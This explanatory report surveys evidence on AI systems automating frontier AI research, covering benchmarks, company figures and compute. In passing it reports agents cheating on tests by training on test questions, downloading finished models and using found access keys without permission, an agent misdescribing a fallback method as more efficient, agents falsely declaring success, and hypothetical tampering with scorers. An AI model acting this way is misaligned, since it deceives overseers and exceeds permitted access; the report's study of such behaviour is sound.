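# Whether AI systems now do frontier AI research, and why investment in computing power still drives progress

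## What AI research consists of, and what counts as an AI doing it

Artificial intelligence research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work of building better AI systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of it at the frontier. Their product is the model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the program that runs on them can write, reason and operate software. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. The companies now use their models to help build the next ones, mostly as agents, which are models that pursue a goal on a computer over many steps, running commands and responding to the results. The companies also keep buying chips and building data centres. It is hard to discuss how far the agents have become researchers, and why computing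 power should still matter so much if they have, without some agreement on what the research consists of.

Definitions of AI R&D and its automation vary. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025, limits AI R&D to work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and counts any use of AI that accelerates that work as automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security, and defines automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the work, whether or not the work speeds up. The second definition of automation is more useful because it leaves open whether automation speeds up the work.

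### From a question to a model

In a hypothetical but ordinary research project, a team studies attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word of a text to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation at that step. The team suspects that most of these comparisons are unnecessary and wants to know whether a model could skip them.

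Choosing that question over others is part of the research. The eight AI researchers and engineers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) distinguished high-level planning, which settles a direction, from detailed planning, which turns an idea into an experiment. High-level planning took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity, so counting hours would understate its importance.

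Then the team designs the experiment. It decides which comparisons to leave out, how small the trial model can be, what data to train it on and which ordinary model to compare it with. A full-sized trial model would cost too much, so the team uses a small one and takes the risk that the results won't hold at a larger size.

Writing the code includes prototyping, performance engineering and debugging. A prototype only has to work. Performance engineering, in Owen's terms, means getting a system to use less memory or calculation, or to run at large scale. In the attention project, this work determines whether the promised saving is achieved, because skipping three quarters of the comparisons gains nothing if the chips sit idle while the program works out which ones to skip. Debugging is always needed, and means reproducing an error, finding its cause and changing the code.

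Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but at scale someone also has to divide the job among many machines, find faulty hardware and watch the logs for signs that training has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring the largest runs involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Finding the cause, an obscure debugging flag, meant testing one setting at a time.

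Suppose the trial model trains a fifth faster but does slightly worse on long documents. The drop may come from skipping comparisons, from a bug, or from noise that would disappear in a second run. Finding out which is part of analysis, which Owen's study lists among the parts of research hardest to automate because it takes deep reasoning in novel situations.

Finally, somebody decides whether the change goes into the next large model. This takes judgement, which researchers call "taste", because other teams propose their own changes, the changes may interact, and a large training run is too expensive to repeat for every combination. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives one example of such a decision, which is whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned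 from a large body of text. Epoch AI breaks the whole research cycle into more than sixty tasks, following the pattern of O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task.

A list of tasks is easier to track than research as a whole, but it has gaps. The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that a big research project contains a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no category. Epoch AI adds that AI systems may come to make progress in ways that humans don't, in which case a list based on human workflows "would completely miss the action".

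### How much of it the AI does

AI's involvement in such a project can vary widely. The table compares four levels of involvement with the scale Epoch AI uses to rate each of its tasks, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement).

| Grade of involvement | What the AI does in the attention project | What people still supply | Nearest rating |
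|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | Finishes a function that a researcher has begun | The design, most decisions, review of everything | 2, "assists" |
| Doing an assigned task | Writes the new attention code to a specification and fixes the errors | The specification, close direction, the joining of the pieces | 3, "collaborates" |
| Running a project under human direction | Takes the question, then designs, runs and analyses the trials | The question, corrections on the way, approval | 4, "leads" |
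| Setting the direction | Decides that attention is the thing to work on | Little or nothing | 5, "autonomous", if the rest also proceeds without people |

The match is approximate, because Epoch AI rates each task separately. An AI could earn a 5 for watching training runs and a 1 for choosing research directions, and an average would hide the difference. Anthropic's essay sorts work by how much the assignment leaves open, with examples from an engineer's career. A beginner is told to fix an export button that isn't working. An experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and devises the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A statement that AI "leads" some share of the research is therefore incomplete without an account of which tasks were included.

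Anthropic has adopted Epoch AI's scale for its internal records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), an AI reaches Anthropic's top level only if it identifies a problem, works out what needs doing, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without human involvement. This is a much stricter standard than completing an assigned task unaided.

Work that AI could take over is also different from work that it has taken over. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. The cost condition excludes an agent that matches a researcher but uses ten times the researcher's salary in computing. Such an agent can do the research, but no company would save money by using it. Even when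 research is automatable, people may keep doing it for years because of slow adoption or regulation. Owen's interviews suggest another reason, which is that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation closely, and they learn those details by doing the work.

One way to judge AI's role in research without relying on job descriptions is to imagine removing the people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes three milestones that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed on this basis. At "adequacy", AI systems could just barely keep the work going without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up the work. Nobody can run this experiment at a real company, but the definitions allow for the case in which AI writes nearly everything and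 the work would still stop without the human staff.

### What the computing is for

Most of the cost of an agent is compute, the amount of calculation a job takes. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. An AI company needs compute for three purposes, and the attention project involves all of them.

Experimental compute is used to test ideas. This includes training a trial model, training an ordinary model for comparison, and repeating the run to check for noise. Training compute is used to train a single model, and for the model a company releases, it means the large final run. Inference compute is used to run existing models. Much of it serves customers, but it also runs the agents that write the attention code and read the logs.

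The three uses compete because a chip running an agent can't train a trial model at the same time. They may also be poor substitutes for one another. A thousand agents with ideas about attention still have to wait for trial models to train, so Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental and inference compute as separate inputs, either of which could become the bottleneck. If the attention change succeeds, the next model will reach a given capability with less training compute, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The company can then use less compute or, more likely, put the saved compute toward a more capable model.

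### How to tell that a model is more capable

Two measures of capability recur in the debate. The first is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take ten minutes or a day. The same model's horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher, such as 80 per cent.

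METR's tasks, such as fine-tuning a small language model, come from a fixed collection. Epoch AI objects that they leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once, amid a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score. Todd counts 37 of them in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of its problems, but combining many lets the ECI place weak and strong models on the same scale. However, a point on the index doesn't correspond to anything as tangible as an hour of work. A model's score can also rise without the model getting any better at choosing what to investigate. Cunningham and colleagues use the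 ECI for their own calculations but acknowledge that both measures have flaws.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that more capable machines would build still more capable ones predates all of these measures. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Cunningham and colleagues think he may have coined. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still defined the subject as software that improves its own code.

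Good's argument depends on a premise he did not defend, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled this premise out in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. If it is false, each generation of machines may improve on the last by less and less. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself had turned to a similar question, which he called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind one gets by putting the gains from the last improvement into the next.

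The self-improvement loop at AI companies today includes human staff, who build each new model with help from existing ones. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls self-improvement "easy" when AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, and "hard" when an AI redesigns itself while preserving its memories and goals. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same vocabulary used for everything from a model that revises its own answers to a system that conducts AI research.

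Even people who use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the company-sized loop define it differently. Researchers at METR have distinguished several uses. Some commentators apply the term whenever models' capabilities feed back into improving models. Others apply it only when the feedback is strong enough for growth faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described recursive self-improvement as AI helping to speed up AI research, and Anthropic said it saw early signs of this. A month later, Anthropic defined it in an essay as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its successor, and wrote "we are not there yet". The two accounts are compatible, although the headlines alone could suggest that the company had changed its mind. Clark has since separated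 a "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the label as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is, meaning how much a one-unit rise in the capabilities of today's models raises the capabilities of the next generation. This is a better question than whether a feedback loop exists, because almost every technology contributes to its own improvement. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computers. Even if AI systems did all of the research, progress would still slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than the systems became better at finding them. The strength of the feedback can change from year to year, and researchers can in principle estimate it from evidence. Progress accelerates by itself only when that strength passes a certain threshold.

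### Doing the work, speeding it up, and making it dangerous

CSET's report describes a scenario in which AI R&D becomes highly automated, its pace accelerates dramatically, and the resulting systems pose extreme risks. Experts disagree about how likely this scenario is. It combines three separate claims, but people in public debate often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

AI can do much of the work without making progress much faster. Suppose that writing code takes half of the attention project's time and agents make it ten times quicker. The project then takes 55 per cent as long as before, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would run only twice as fast, because the other half, waiting for trial models and making decisions, would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic's essay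 applies it to organisations, identifying human review of code as the current bottleneck.

Progress can also speed up a good deal while people still do essential parts of the work, so the continued need for human researchers doesn't show that progress hasn't accelerated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes the argument in a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.

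How dangerous automated AI research is depends largely on which research speeds up. Faster research on safeguards would help, though Chan and colleagues suspect that safety is harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. They also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that the research process needs and the oversight it gets. Even without speeding up progress, agents can widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check, or by leaving staff so far from the details that they no longer recognise errors. Automation could also shrink the gap, because agents leave extensive logs of their work and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept.

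## How AI systems perform when tested on AI research

The best agents now often match or beat skilled people at pieces of AI research that a program can score. They still fall well short when an expert has to read a finished paper and decide whether it answers the question. Many published tests measure how well agents write and speed up code, a few measure how well they run a research project, and almost none measure how well they choose one.

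### Making code faster

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a version of Claude, its family of models. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

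Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is sounder, since they all had the same setup. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because four to eight hours is a short time for this kind of work and Anthropic gives no figure for what a good engineer would reach in a week.

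The NanoGPT speedrun tests AI systems on code that leaves much less room for improvement. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time, using eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. In runs from July 2026, six AI models started from one of the March 2026 records, each with up to $10,000 for model calls and GPU time. Claude Opus 4.8 shortened the training by about 1.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent, roughly as much as one or two human contributions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when the code was run again.

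People were still improving the speedrun steadily, at very roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent. On that estimate, Opus 4.8 is better value than people for budgets up to about $3,300, its "expenditure horizon". This figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the cost of human labour. If a human improvement of 1 per cent costs only $1,000, the horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but saw little novelty in them, since most were adjustments to settings. Agents seem to be very good at finding easy improvements, but people had already found most of these on NanoGPT.

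AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important operation in the training of Gemini, Google's main model, 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The total fell by less because the operation takes up only a small part of the training time (an example of Amdahl's law), but 1 per cent of the cost of a frontier training run is still a lot of money. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, point out that AlphaEvolve needs a human expert to define a clear measure of success in advance. The same is true of most of the successes that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list in their survey of the field. One of these is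 a large automated search over NanoGPT training settings by the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents beat a human baseline.

### Training a better model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can improve a model rather than speed up its training. The agent gets a small language model that has learned from text but can't yet act as an assistant, one benchmark on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours on a single GPU. It finds its own data on the web and writes its own training code. Pairing four models with seven benchmarks gives 28 such tasks. The human baseline comes from the versions of these models that their developers post-trained and released.

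*TrainExplorer* (2026) adds scores for newer agents and for its own system, in which several agents work from a plan based on more than 300 research papers. The table gives the overall score and two of its parts, function calling (writing correct requests to other software) and competition mathematics.

| What improved the small models | Overall score (%) | Function calling (%) | Competition mathematics (%) |
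|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| A few worked examples in the prompt, no training | 18.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 47.1 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 7.5 |
| *TrainExplorer*, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 11.4 |
| The developers' own post-training | 51.1 | 85.0 | 29.2 |

Progress was fast between the release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and the November 2026 results, but the early scores were less impressive than they seem. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the overall score by two thirds as much as Opus 4.6 did with ten hours of training. The developers had the advantage of thousands of GPU-hours, but their models had to be good at everything, whereas the agent prepared for a single benchmark each time. That narrower goal makes the agent's wins on function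 calling less surprising and its poor results in mathematics look worse, although ten hours may be too little for a skill that hard to teach.

The way an agent works has a large effect on its score. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, and more than seven points higher with the planning system. *TrainExplorer* attributes the difference partly to "strategy lock-in", in which an agent left to itself picks a familiar training method and keeps adjusting it. The agent's strategy switch rate was 9.5 per cent in Claude Code and 37.5 per cent under the planning system. An agent left to itself also tends to change several things in one experiment, so it can't tell which change helped.

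Rank and colleagues found that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A second AI model checks for such violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. The accuracy of the published scores therefore depends on how well the second model detects cheating.

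In October 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on a task much larger than a ten-hour job on one GPU and closer to real product development. Ten frontier models from ten companies each post-trained the same 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours, $300 for its own model calls and up to six days, and nobody told it which benchmarks would count. All ten produced a working assistant. The best assistant, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the raw model and Nvidia's finished version across 12 benchmarks.

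People also compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. Nvidia's version came first in the raw vote but tied with Astra's model after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. The adjustment was reasonable, since the longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes. But Nvidia's version answered with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it was not at full strength. Using more of the budget didn't reliably help. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, and voters still rated its model above two others whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

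The agents then received the votes on their own models and three more days of training time. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to Nvidia's version in the adjusted ratings, while benchmark scores barely changed. DeepSeek's agent gained the most, and its model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508. The instructions had not mentioned safety, and after the first round, three of the ten models gave more harmful help than the raw model on a test of dangerous requests.

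The most favourable result for agents comes from *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026), which tested them on six jobs that together span much of the work of building an AI agent. The jobs include training a language model from scratch, training a coding agent by trial and error, and writing the software that serves a 320-billion-parameter model to users. The agents had four to twelve hours per job, a bare starting codebase and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built reference on all six. The other ten agents averaged just under half its overall score.

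Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they suggest that Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", by which they mean the point where agents take full charge of AI development. The references are existing software and published recipes, so no human team worked toward the same target in the same twelve hours. SGLang, the serving software the agent had to beat, handles many models and kinds of traffic, while the agent had to serve one model to one kind of user. Much of the reference software is also public, and Opus 5.5 may have learned its design in training. Most importantly, people had already decided what to build and how to score it. Even so, building a working engine for a model of that size in twelve hours is serious engineering, and most of the other agents did not come close.

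### Reproducing published results

Researchers usually have to reproduce a paper's results before they can improve on them. In CORE-Bench, an AI agent receives the code and data from a published paper, reruns the code and checks whether the results hold. According to Anthropic's essay, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

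PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write the code from the paper's description. In its 2025 results, agents did better than people under short time limits and worse under long ones, much like the later pattern on NanoGPT. Both benchmarks leave out a difficulty of original research, which is telling whether an unexpected result is a mistake or a discovery. Someone has already established that the experiment works, so an agent that gets a different result knows it has made a mistake.

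### Choosing the next step

Day-to-day research consists largely of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic has tested how well various Claude models make these decisions, using records of its own staff at work. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher took a wrong turn. Each model saw the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

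Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than the win rates themselves, because Anthropic chose moments at which the human had done badly. On another 127 moments, where the human's step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The real mix of the two kinds of moment in a researcher's work is unknown, but if it were half and half, and the 20 per cent held for Mythos Preview, the model would win about 42 per cent overall.

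The model's suggestions were also never carried out. The judge had a record of how the human's choice turned out but had to predict how the model's would have, and a proposal that sounds sensible has an advantage over one whose faults are on record. The judge was also a Claude model, which may favour the way Claude models reason. Finally, the test covered only decisions within a project that a person had already chosen, so a model could do well on it without being able to judge whether the project was worth six months.

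### Running a whole project

Anthropic published the best result on a complete research project in April 2026. The project addressed an AI safety question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

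The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also had about ten times as many working hours as the two people, assuming a forty-hour week. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This last limitation is the most damaging, because a technique for supervising models is of little use if it fails on the models that need supervision.

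Other groups have had their systems write papers about their work and sent them to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, which had one of three papers pass review at a 2025 workshop, and Intology's Zochi, whose paper was accepted at a major language-research conference with some human help on the manuscript. They give this kind of evidence little weight. A developer can submit many papers and publicise only those that are accepted. Review decisions also depend heavily on chance. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

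Trehan and Chopra are unusual in reporting their failures. They divided the research process among six AI agents and pursued four ideas. Three failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required first authors to be AI systems and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The systems were from 2025, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, so their success rate is out of date, but their mistakes are still instructive. In one project, the plan called for a new combination of two methods. When training ran into time limits after 1 per cent of the steps, the agent replaced it with a simpler standard algorithm and described the replacement as more efficient. Other agents declared success when the results plainly showed failure. The process was also not fully autonomous, since people ended most of the failed experiments and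 toned down the paper's claims before submission.

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues devised a stricter test called a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that the answers could not be looked up, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit and full web access. The papers' own authors, who knew the subject as well as anyone, then graded the results.

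The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but had no complaint about the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help mainly on logistics such as credentials and a bug in the agent software. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

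The agents followed up poorly on those hypotheses. They ran tests on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up. The agent on the persona project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on tabular data tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

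A copy of the model refereed the agents' work and did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats until their claims were modest enough to defend, and never revisited the design of the study. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs for fabricated or hidden results and found no significant cases.

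Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's answer to their own question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures, so they aren't specific to one model or setup. But both models are older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result is good evidence about AI systems in mid-2026 and weaker evidence about those at the end of the year.

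### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizon puts results from many tests on a common scale, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about twelve hours a year after that. The horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. These figures are for a 50 per cent success rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon for 80 per cent success was about five times shorter, and that models did much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure.

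METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it treats estimates above that as unreliable with its present tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls through 50 per cent, so METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the horizon lies beyond them, and a result on one or two tasks can change the estimate greatly. New models can therefore keep improving without METR being able to measure by how much.

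The data was already sparse before this. The post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored. The tasks' topics are public, so a company could train its models on similar material and raise its score, perhaps unintentionally.

Cheating complicates the count further. Suppose a collection has ten tasks that take a person about twenty hours each, and a model passes six, two of them by tampering with the program that scores the work. If the evaluator accepts all six, the success rate is 60 per cent and the horizon is above twenty hours, but if the evaluator counts those two as failures, the rate is 40 per cent and the horizon is below twenty hours. Neither result is quite right, because the model didn't do those two tasks but might have done them honestly if there had been no shortcut.

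Cost is less of a problem on such tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. For work that resembles METR's tasks, that would easily meet the cost condition in Cunningham and colleagues' definition of automatable research. The agents' failures on NanoGPT and in the two rejected papers were not due to a lack of budget.

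### What the successes have in common

An agent that can score its own attempts in minutes can make progress even when most of them fail, because it will keep trying new things all night. The speed tests and the project on weak supervisors allowed this. The persona project had no such score, so the agent had to judge whether an experiment was good enough to learn from, and it stopped after five hours.

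AI could supply the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI judge of research could drive fast progress, because developers could train agents using its verdicts. The AI referees in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, but this doesn't show that they can tell good research from bad, since a referee that rejects everything would have done the same.

Agents have also been tested on building benchmarks. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI research agents design cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks, and compared the results with 14 full benchmarks. The agents struggled to beat a sample of public tasks put together by people. They repaired faulty questions after trial runs, but some of their tests still cut answers short, ran out of budget or let a handful of questions decide the score for a whole subject. *Aligning Autoresearch*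 (2026), which had agents create benchmarks for research agents, also concluded that the work still requires people. These are early results, and designing a test is a narrower job than judging a paper. For now, though, people still supply much of the feedback that agents use so well.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy, and warn that narrow capabilities could advance rapidly without broad ones. Even within AI research, agents might become excellent at some kinds of optimisation but stay weak at others, and those weaknesses would then slow overall progress.

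Anthropic draws a bolder conclusion from similar facts, arguing that great new ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. If that is right, an agent that can't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper could still do most of the work that advances frontier AI. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-defined score.

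## What AI companies report about AI's part in their own research

Outsiders can't tell how much of frontier development consists of the well-scored work that agents are good at. The companies can judge this better because they hold the code, internal messages and records of computing use, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures from them. Most of these figures measure how much of the work AI does, and far fewer indicate whether the research goes faster as a result. The best evidence on speed comes from an investigation METR carried out at Anthropic in the autumn.

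CSET said the evidence on automated AI R&D depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies choose what to count and when to publish it. Which way this biases the figures is unclear, since the same number can attract investors and alarm regulators.

### Who writes the code

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The share is measured in lines of code, and it misses some of Claude's lines because the system that attributes them has gaps. The remainder includes code that other software generates automatically, as well as code written by people.

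Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. This wider count may be more relevant to research. In the attention project, much of the code for a trial model would be scripts that the team runs a few times and throws away.

Google first put AI's share of its new code at 25 per cent, then 50 and later 75. These figures cover the whole company, including its search engine, maps and phone software, so they are weak evidence of how much AI contributes to its AI research.

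The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026 as the agents worked alone for longer. If people still wrote a fifth of the code, engineers would be writing 60 per cent more by hand than in 2024. That is unlikely because most of them now direct and review Claude's work, so Claude's share is probably well above 80 per cent.

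Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic saved four years of labour only if it would otherwise have assigned someone to the job.

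Anthropic reports that its staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude also reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic checked this reviewer against past claude.ai failures and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, which makes it useful as a first check but leaves many bugs for people to find.

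### Anthropic's automation index

Research includes choosing questions and interpreting results as well as writing code, so the share of code written by AI doesn't measure AI's share of research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index is a prototype that the company plans to update regularly.

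To build the index, Anthropic collects records of its AI research and engineering, including Slack messages and internal documents. Its own models then use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5, to rate how much of the work AI did. At AL3 people direct the AI closely, while at AL4 they give it a high-level prompt and supervise. The index gives the share of the work at each level, and Mint reports the results for August.

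| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5, autonomous | None |
| AL4, leads | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| AL3, collaborates | At least 64%, by subtraction |
| AL2 or below | Under 10% |

The headline figure depends on how the index weights different kinds of work. Suppose a team completes ten tasks in a week. Claude leads eight, all small repairs, and people handle the other two, which are decisions about what to try next. Claude's share is 80 per cent if every task counts equally, but 50 per cent if the two decisions count for half of the week's work. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would lower Claude's share further, because the tasks it leads take little human time.

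The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided that the weights and the rating standard stayed the same. But the increase from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months may exaggerate the change in what Claude can do. If many tasks were already close to the line between AL3 and AL4, a moderate improvement would push them across it.

The ratings may also be unreliable because Claude models produce them. A model may take a confident message about an agent's work as proof that the agent did it, or judge a related model generously. Outside reviewers could test this by rating a sample of the same records. Anthropic says it will embed independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures like this one.

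### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company has met the first target "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days.

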